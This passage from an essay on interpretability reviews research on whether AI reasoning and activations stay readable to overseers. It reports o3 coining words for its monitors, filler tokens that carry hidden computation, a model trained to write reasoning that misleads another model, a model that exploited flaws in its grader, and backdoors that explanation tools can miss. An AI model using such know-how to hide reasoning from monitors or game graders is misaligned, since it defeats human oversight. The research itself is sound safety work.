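*The unintelligibility is ours* tests this idea by counting tokens. In a puzzle about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full word is one token, but each abbreviation is two. Writing out the words in one abbreviated passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The Chinese phrases sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it probably copied the mistake from human notes in its training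 data. If so, the clipped style is mostly human shorthand, and people can learn to read it.

OpenAI's o3 is a stronger example of language changing during training. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 from before its safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring it from outside the task.

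People worked out these meanings only after extensive manual review. Ordinary words with new meanings may be a bigger problem for an overseer than obvious gibberish. An overseer who sees "disclaim disclaim illusions" knows they have not understood it, but "scoreboard" in the middle of a game seems to need no explanation.

Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from o3. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a participant in the o3 research argues that words will drift like this by default unless developers act to prevent it. If so, the clear English of other models may only show that their developers used training pressure to make the reasoning look clear. Critics reply that no other company's models write anything nearly as strange, including some that are more capable than o3. They suspect that o3 had a poor starting point or a flawed training process. Outsiders can't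 easily settle the dispute because companies rarely disclose how they train the reasoning.

Odd vocabulary doesn't necessarily defeat monitoring. According to a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, one comparison of model families found o3's reasoning more useful for monitoring than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though Claude's reasoning reads like ordinary English.

### Can another reader use the reasoning?

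Clear prose can also leave out what matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures two properties of reasoning text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. "The answer is 5" is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage. A language model scores both properties, which is quick, but the scores depend on the model used.

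In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead test whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning. They give the weaker model the opening part of that reasoning and ask it to finish the problem, then repeat this with longer and longer parts. The stronger model's score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these lengths. Text that means something only to the stronger model would not raise the score, because the weaker model could not use it.

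They applied the test to 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, using two small models as readers. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on the test. Its reasoning is short and may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. More accurate models tended to score somewhat worse, with a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly the reverse order. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, came first on the test, so a highly capable model can still write reasoning that weaker ones can use.

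R1, the model at the centre of the illegibility dispute, came third. This is evidence against private content in its reasoning, but the test used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, and Jose had found more illegibility on harder questions.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether a high score makes monitoring easier. They asked small models to judge whether pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, when a stronger model had a high score, the pieces that the small models flagged were more likely to contain a real error. The rank correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural ones. On graduate-level science questions, the correlation for planted errors disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning, and the correlation for natural errors was negative. Small models probably don't know enough science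 to check the facts, even when the reasoning is clear. The researchers did not test human readers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix poor coverage, because a model can often improve its answers without improving its written steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which cutting the reasoning short left the model's answers essentially unchanged. On matrix problems, the model learned shortcuts, and its reasoning often shrank to a general plan that a reader could not use to check the result.

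### Help from text with no content

In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda showed in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that a model can benefit from text that contains no reasoning. They asked 13 leading models to answer arithmetic problems without writing any steps. In some runs, they placed filler tokens between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it could not contain information about a particular answer.

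Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step problems and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. (Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the multi-step problems, but the researchers could not insert the filler themselves, which may have biased the result.) Some models gained nothing, and written reasoning helps much more than filler.

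The extra tokens may help partly by allowing the model more computation before it has to answer. In one open model, Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier could predict the right answer from the activations at the filler tokens better than it could without filler. But as with race in X-rays, information that a classifier can read from activations may not affect the output. In another test, the benefit remained even when the filler tokens had no access to information from the question, so part of it must come from something other than extra work on the problem.

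Filler also helped Claude Opus 4.5 follow an extra instruction that required a calculation it never wrote down. On the easiest version, its success rate rose from 33.5% to 44.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. It did not rise significantly on harder versions, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that a model could evade a monitor this way in a realistic setting.

These results complicate the test of removing the text, because removing filler also makes answers worse, and another reader learns nothing from it, just as with text that has a private meaning. So even if illegible reasoning improves a model's answers, it may have no hidden meaning. A better test would be to replace the strange text with meaningless text of the same length. If accuracy stayed the same, the particular words would not matter.

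There is little evidence that language models' written reasoning contains meaning only they understand. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to carry reasoning about one question inside text about another, but in every version of the experiment the model found an easier way to earn the reward. In a separate experiment, it learned to write reasoning that misled another model while still answering correctly itself. That reasoning was in ordinary English, and the researchers could describe the trick once they had seen it.

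Filler is hard to oversee because the text contains nothing to translate. Any useful computation is in the activations, so Baherwani and colleagues suggest monitoring those. An overseer could read the activations only if some tool turned them into words.

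## Are these cues beyond human concepts, or only unnamed?

Turning a model's activations into words only works if people have, or could learn, the concepts involved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that this is true of nearly all the concepts that matter. One way to test this is to take cues that look foreign and see how well people can learn them.

### Can people sense a perturbation?

The panda's perturbation is too faint to see, but somewhat larger ones might influence people's judgments without their knowing why. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested this on 38 people. The researchers computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255. People can notice a change of that size, but it does not make a cat look like a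 dog to anyone with time to study the picture. Participants saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and found that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over this control (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*).

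The perturbation might have covered up parts of the picture that people needed. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the real perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones, so covering up those parts may explain some of the effect. The earlier study provides partial evidence against this explanation. It showed people, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and let them answer only "cat" or "dog". They chose the perturbation's target more than half the time, which covering up the aeroplane would not explain.

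Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with nearly 400 people each, no time limit, and changes of only 2 to 16 steps. In one of them, people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. People's answers for the same pair changed with the question, so they were not just choosing the sharper picture. On average, their choices matched the networks' about 56% of the time.

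With changes of 2 steps, people's choices matched the networks' 52% of the time. The choices of a network that was not used to make the perturbations matched 85.3% of the time. At a rate of 52%, it takes about 2,500 judgements for the result to be two standard errors away from guessing. People seem to be slightly sensitive to these patterns, but far too little to help an overseer looking at a single picture.

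People responded more to perturbations from a network that relied somewhat more on shape. These perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people do have a word for edges.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict the mistakes of AlexNet, a network that labels images. They used 48 computer-made patterns that AlexNet confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". They told 200 people to think like a machine and choose between AlexNet's label and a random one. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than guessing.

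Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that second way of counting. Zhou and Firestone reported that when they offered all 48 labels at once, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. But matching the network on 2 of the 48 images was enough to count as agreeing, and by that measure about 45% of blindfolded people would have agreed. Of the 335 people who took the two versions of this test, none matched the network on half of the images. The average agreement in Zhou and Firestone's experiments was as follows.

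| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |

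All of these beat guessing, but Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude similarities to rule out bad answers. For example, the network labels one pattern, a bright orange curve, "volcano". That is easy to guess if the other options are unrelated, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. Across ten such patterns, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives, but only 28.5% with alternatives like these. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident with a thousand labels to choose from.

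They also made new images that look like static, each of which a network confidently labelled as some object. People shown three of these images at a time did no better than chance at picking the one that matched a given object. So people can predict some of these mistakes from colour and curvature, but other images made to fool the same kinds of network give them no cues they can use. I doubt more practice would help much with the static, although neither team trained people over a long period.

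### Fragments of familiar features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest why people might respond to such patterns. They propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated quirks of the data.

To test this, they trained classifiers on random-label and shifted-label sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images rebuilt to keep only the sturdy features. In the shifted-label set, the visible content always had the wrong label. If the fragile patterns are unrelated to the sturdy ones, a classifier trained on that set should therefore do worse than guessing on the rebuilt images.

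On CIFAR-10 it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how the researchers rebuilt the images, compared with 10% for guessing. On larger photographs in nine classes it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing. The CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance, but the result on larger photographs is hard to dismiss unless the rebuilt images still contained some fragile patterns. If Springer and colleagues are right, part of the cue may already have a name. An overseer given the name "nose texture" would know roughly where to look, but not which invisible change to the nose will fool the classifier.

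### Addition on a circle

A network's workings can also look foreign until somebody finds the right mathematics to describe them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that adds numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols and trained on 30% of the possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right.

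The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle

360° × k × a / 113,

and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. At frequency 14, leaving out full turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 50 becomes 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.77 and 0.34, and their sines are 0.64 and 0.94. To get the cosine of the combined angle, the network uses a rule from school trigonometry:

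cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86.

A similar rule gives the sine, −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is the angle for 37.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. The right answer has a difference of 0° and scores 1. But at frequency 14 the answer 45 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, so one frequency is not enough. The network uses five and adds up the scores. The table shows the right answer, 45, and the wrong answer that comes closest overall, with all five frequencies weighted equally. (The entries are rounded.)

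| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on this method. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Few people would think of adding 100 and 50 this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it.

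Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed worse. Earlier analyses found that networks used every frequency at once, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Once the analysis sorted numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network turned out to be adding on a circle again.

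This is probably the best warning against calling a mechanism alien too early. Researchers could see the whole network but lacked the right way to list the numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in a network that answers sums by generating images. But one description does not fit every network in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums, though its title suggests that a single algorithm underlies them.

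Language models do something similar with ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add by rotating along it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. An overseer who relied on that explanation would have had a clear description of a method the model didn't use.

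Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because mathematicians had worked out the theory of these circles long before anyone trained a network. There may be no such theory for the patterns in chest X-rays.

### Teaching grandmasters without words

Chess is a test case in which people did not already have the theory. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from it that people lacked (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

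They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this version improved on new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they dropped concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games.

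Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
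| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead. Chess players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

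The sample is tiny, and scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues also point out that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that had studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped settle this. The researchers also chose concepts because they looked teachable, so we can't infer from the result what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

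Still, the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without a written description of the concept, which the researchers struggled to write. An overseer might learn to recognise a failure from examples in the same way. That would require examples of the failure and an overseer with enough expertise. The cue would also have to be something people can perceive, as chess pieces are, which rules out faint speckles.

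Other work on chess gives mixed evidence about how much such programs' concepts differ from human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human concepts emerged in AlphaZero during training, although that training included no human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Simple classifiers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but typically with only 50% to 65% accuracy from a deep layer.

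Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deep layers drift towards alien representations, but failing to find six familiar concepts in a layer does not show that it contains unfamiliar ones. The familiar concepts may fade because a network about to output a move no longer needs to track, for example, who controls the centre.

### Coining a word for a machine's concept

Hewitt and colleagues want to go further than examples and give machine concepts names. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. They trained one word to stand for a human idea of response length, another for variety, and a third for what the model itself rates as a good response. People can then use these words in ordinary sentences.

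A new word does not by itself explain a concept. If a model's idea of a good response differs from ours, calling it "good" hides the difference, while an invented name at least reminds people that they do not know what it means. Hewitt and colleagues add that people can learn such a word only if the concept lies just beyond what they already understand, which is why grandmasters were well suited to learning from AlphaZero.

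In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe their new words in English. One description of a word trained on incorrect answers referred to answers that lacked completeness and coherence. The team tested such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. This is similar to the test by prediction, but with the model as the reader. Worryingly, some descriptions passed because they contained words that had the right effect on the model but seemed to people unrelated to the concept. So a description in plain English can still work through a meaning that only the model attaches to it.

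In these experiments, people chose most of the concepts, such as flattery and length, in advance. The results show that the method can put a known concept into a model and get it back out. Whether it can do the same for a cue nobody has thought of is a harder question.

### A weakness that people could describe but not repair

The Go program KataGo had a defect that was simple to describe once somebody found it. KataGo plays better than any person, and researchers found the defect by training a second program solely to beat it. The second program was not good at Go in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this program won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save its stones.

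The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that barely searched ahead, and 973 of 1,000 against one that examined 4,096 positions before each move. Human experts could learn the trick from the games and beat KataGo without a computer's help. "It misjudges large rings" is a legible description because it is short, people can see the cue on the board, and it predicts when the program will lose. But no one foresaw this weakness, even though generations of players had studied Go and many had played against such programs.

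KataGo's developers then added training against the ring strategy. The original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network with almost no search, and none of 400 when the network searched further. After some more training, the attacker could beat the updated networks too. It still used a ring, but in one published game the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. That game was against a version that examined 100,000 positions before each move.

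In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network design. Newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the ring. An earlier weakness, which let attackers trick KataGo into passing its turn too soon, was much easier to fix because programmers could write a rule against it.

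People seem to have understood that rings trigger the failure, but not what KataGo computes wrongly about them. A good description of the cue let people anticipate and exploit the failure, but it didn't tell them how to fix it, so they could only supply more rings and hope that training would generalise.

### How alien could the concepts become?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) reports a conjecture by Olah, an interpretability researcher, about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they have only confused versions of the right concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisper and easier for people to recognise. Past that point, models may find better concepts than ours, which would look increasingly alien.

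AlphaZero is a reasonable test case because it is well past human ability. It has many human concepts and some that were new to world champions, who could apparently learn at least a few of them. This fits the milder version of the last part of Olah's curve, in which new concepts take effort to learn. It gives little support to the stronger version, in which people could not learn them at all, but Schut and colleagues selected concepts in a way that could hardly have produced such support.

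The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that a cue may instead be an artefact of how a network processes its input, neither a real property of the world nor noise. A similar artefact is lens flare in a photograph, which is not an object in the scene but can tell someone who knows how a lens works where the sun was. Ignoring such artefacts would throw away useful information, but it would be risky to trust them without understanding how they arise. On this view, we often need to explain the network and the data together, and searching the input alone for a missing concept may be a mistake.

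Others expect the gap to close by itself. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow more capable, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when one learns from images and another from text. They attribute this to the networks all modelling the same world. If people's concepts also reflect that world, better models should become easier to understand. Hewitt and colleagues doubt this, partly because a program that surpasses people must do something that people do not yet know how to do.

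The hypothesis also depends on networks converging on concepts that people share, but networks can agree with one another without sharing people's concepts. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 patterns that ten different networks labelled with high confidence and almost always identically. When people had to choose among four plausible labels, they picked the networks' answer slightly less often than chance. These were older image classifiers, and newer models may be closer to people. But finding the same feature in many networks is not, on its own, a reason to expect that it has a human name.

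## How much of a model do current explanations leave out?

An overseer can't read a language model's activations directly, and there are too many for researchers to interpret by hand. Two tools now automate part of this work. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into features, which a language model then labels. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the whole activation. Both leave something out, and their usual scores don't reliably show whether the missing part matters.

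### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x̂ is the copy, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to bring the copy as close to x as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths in f at zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.

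Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The feature "French" has the direction (1, 0), and "cooking" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder might describe the activation (2.3, 1.5) as French at strength 1 plus cooking at strength 2, which gives (2.2, 1.6). The remaining (0.1, −0.1) belongs to no feature, so it gets no label.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B that turns activations of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, of which typically fewer than 1% are active at once. Ronge and colleagues recount that Anthropic built a far larger one, with about 34 million features for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and that its researchers still thought the list of features was orders of magnitude short of complete. Nobody has defined precisely what a complete list would be.

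### Why labels go wrong

A language model labels each feature by what the texts that activate it have in common. It might label a feature "mathematics" if the active words are "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", or "misspellings" if they are "freind" and "adress". Another model then tests the label, for example by using it to pick out, from a mixture of texts, the ones that activate the feature.

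A label can predict a feature's activations badly for three reasons. The model may use a property that people have no concept for. The autoencoder may have divided the model's activations so that the feature doesn't correspond to anything the model uses. Or the labeller may have missed a pattern that a more careful reader would see.

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to sort the Gemma features by what had gone wrong. Each researcher spent about two hours and gave a final verdict on 85 to 106 features by hand. A program then learned from their choices and sorted the rest.

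| Verdict | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No pattern in the texts | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labeller missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These percentages are rough. On 233 harder-than-average features that the team later examined more carefully, the program's verdicts scored 0.23 to 0.29 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65. When the team relied on automatic scores alone, 58% of the features with no visible pattern passed as well explained.

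Scoring features one at a time can also miss a fault that involves two. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label for the "state" feature, "references to 'state'", was accurate, but the first feature had an arbitrary gap that a researcher noticed only by reading the two side by side.

Kim and colleagues blame the autoencoder for features with no visible pattern. They may usually be right, but a feature that tracked a property humans have no name for would also look to the three researchers like a set of texts with nothing in common. Telling such a feature from one caused by the autoencoder requires an experiment on the model.

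### Features that are active much of the time

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on another puzzling group of features. A sparse autoencoder should produce features that are rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. Many researchers suspected that these features were a side effect of training.

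The team took an autoencoder for the smaller Gemma 2 2B and erased the directions of its frequently active features from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no frequently active features. When the team instead erased the same number of rarely active features, the new autoencoder still learned frequently active ones. So the frequently active features reflect something in the model.

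Some of these features turned out to have simple descriptions. One kind tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Another raises or lowers the chance that the next token starts with a particular letter. A third affects how certain the model is about its next token, without favouring any particular token. A labeller that sees only the texts that activate a feature would struggle to describe this third kind, because the useful description is of the feature's effect on the output.

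Other features seem to change their meaning with the text. One opposing pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such features and asked a language model to judge which topic the resulting text was closer to. The judge could not tell in 2% to 5% of cases when the topics came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. If these features mark whichever topic is active, they can be described briefly, but a labeller comparing examples from many documents would probably find no pattern.

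Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the frequently active features, and they suspect that some of the rest are mixtures of rarer ones. Still, researchers could partly interpret features that had looked like noise once they asked a better question about them.

### Turning a whole activation into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which have no fixed list of features. The method uses three copies of the language model.

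1. The first copy stays fixed. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in its prompt in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. It also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

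The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and the double bars mean distance. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If the average squared distance from the original is 10 for that guess and 3 for activations rebuilt from the descriptions, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variance.

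The descriptions can still capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with a few related words. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and when it did, the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

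The same descriptions contain many false details. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), points out that one description for the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. In the version for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about particular names and 24% about other details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other methods. A claim about what the model was considering is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which they can read.

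### Does a good score mean a true description?

The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code and still get an excellent score. This seems to have begun in some early runs, where the text became garbled while the score rose.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on readable summaries, in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. The team looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information depends little on exact wording.

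Independent researchers tested how much the summaries matter, using Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They first ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage. Training removed the sentence from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and wasted space. Praise of Carthage spread through the summaries took a little longer to disappear.

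In the harder test, Claude was asked to make every statement in the summaries false. A language model later judged whether the finished descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | FVE before main training | FVE at the end | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two versions rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one produced about ten times as many true claims as the other. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

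This may be partly because the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A version trained only on the part of each summary about the last word reached 0.67. False statements can also carry information if they are consistent. Suppose the descriptions of texts about Latin American textiles always mention Portuguese fishing villages. The reconstructor can learn what the villages stand for, even though the description would mislead a person. Paraphrasing would not expose this, because a good paraphrase would still mention the villages.

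The test used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup. The descriptions for Claude are far more accurate, but the Claude Opus 4.6 version scored only 0.61, lower than both Qwen versions, so the score is a poor way to compare how truthful descriptions are.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may not be able to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name its trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the model's activations. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so reading every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each version of the method also covers only one layer.

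### Small omissions that matter

Even if every description were true, the fraction of variance explained would not measure safety, because it is an average over all inputs. Suppose a backdoor has its own component in the activations. This component holds 5% of the variance when the trigger is present, which happens on one input in 100,000. If all inputs vary about equally, its share of the total variance is

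0.05 × 1/100,000 = 0.0000005, or 0.00005%.

Leaving the component out would lower a score of 0.7 to 0.6999995. Nobody would notice the difference, and training would barely penalize it. A harmless feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance on 1% of inputs contributes twenty times as much to the total, so an autoencoder with room for only one of the two would score higher by keeping the harmless one.

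Large omissions can be harmless. Sun and colleagues describe a group of directions that account for much of an activation's size but have little direct effect on the next token. A tool that ignored them could score much lower and still describe most of what determines the model's answers.

An alternative is to replace the activations with their copies and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This measure ignores differences that don't affect the output, but it is also an average, so a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 inputs barely changes it.

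An autoencoder's features also depend on the text it is trained on. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the grader. The amount of variance these tools cover does not measure whether people can use them to find such a defect.

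### Must an explanation choose between faithful and readable?

Better tools may not fully close the gap. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an explanation can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while a model relies on patterns they can't see. An explanation that mentioned only ears and whiskers, for example, would be easy to read but would leave out part of the real reason. On this view, getting explanations that are both faithful and readable requires training the model differently.

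The argument is sound for a model that relies on such patterns and an audience that can't learn them, but both conditions vary. Adversarial training reduced models' reliance on these patterns, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat, and people have learned to read some mechanisms that once looked foreign, such as addition on a circle. So the argument shows that some models can't have a fully readable explanation, but not how many.

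Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more general result, which is about length instead of vocabulary. They show that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex task, a model that performs well, an explanation people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. For a question x, an answer y and an explanation e of how the model responds to x, they prove that

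−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

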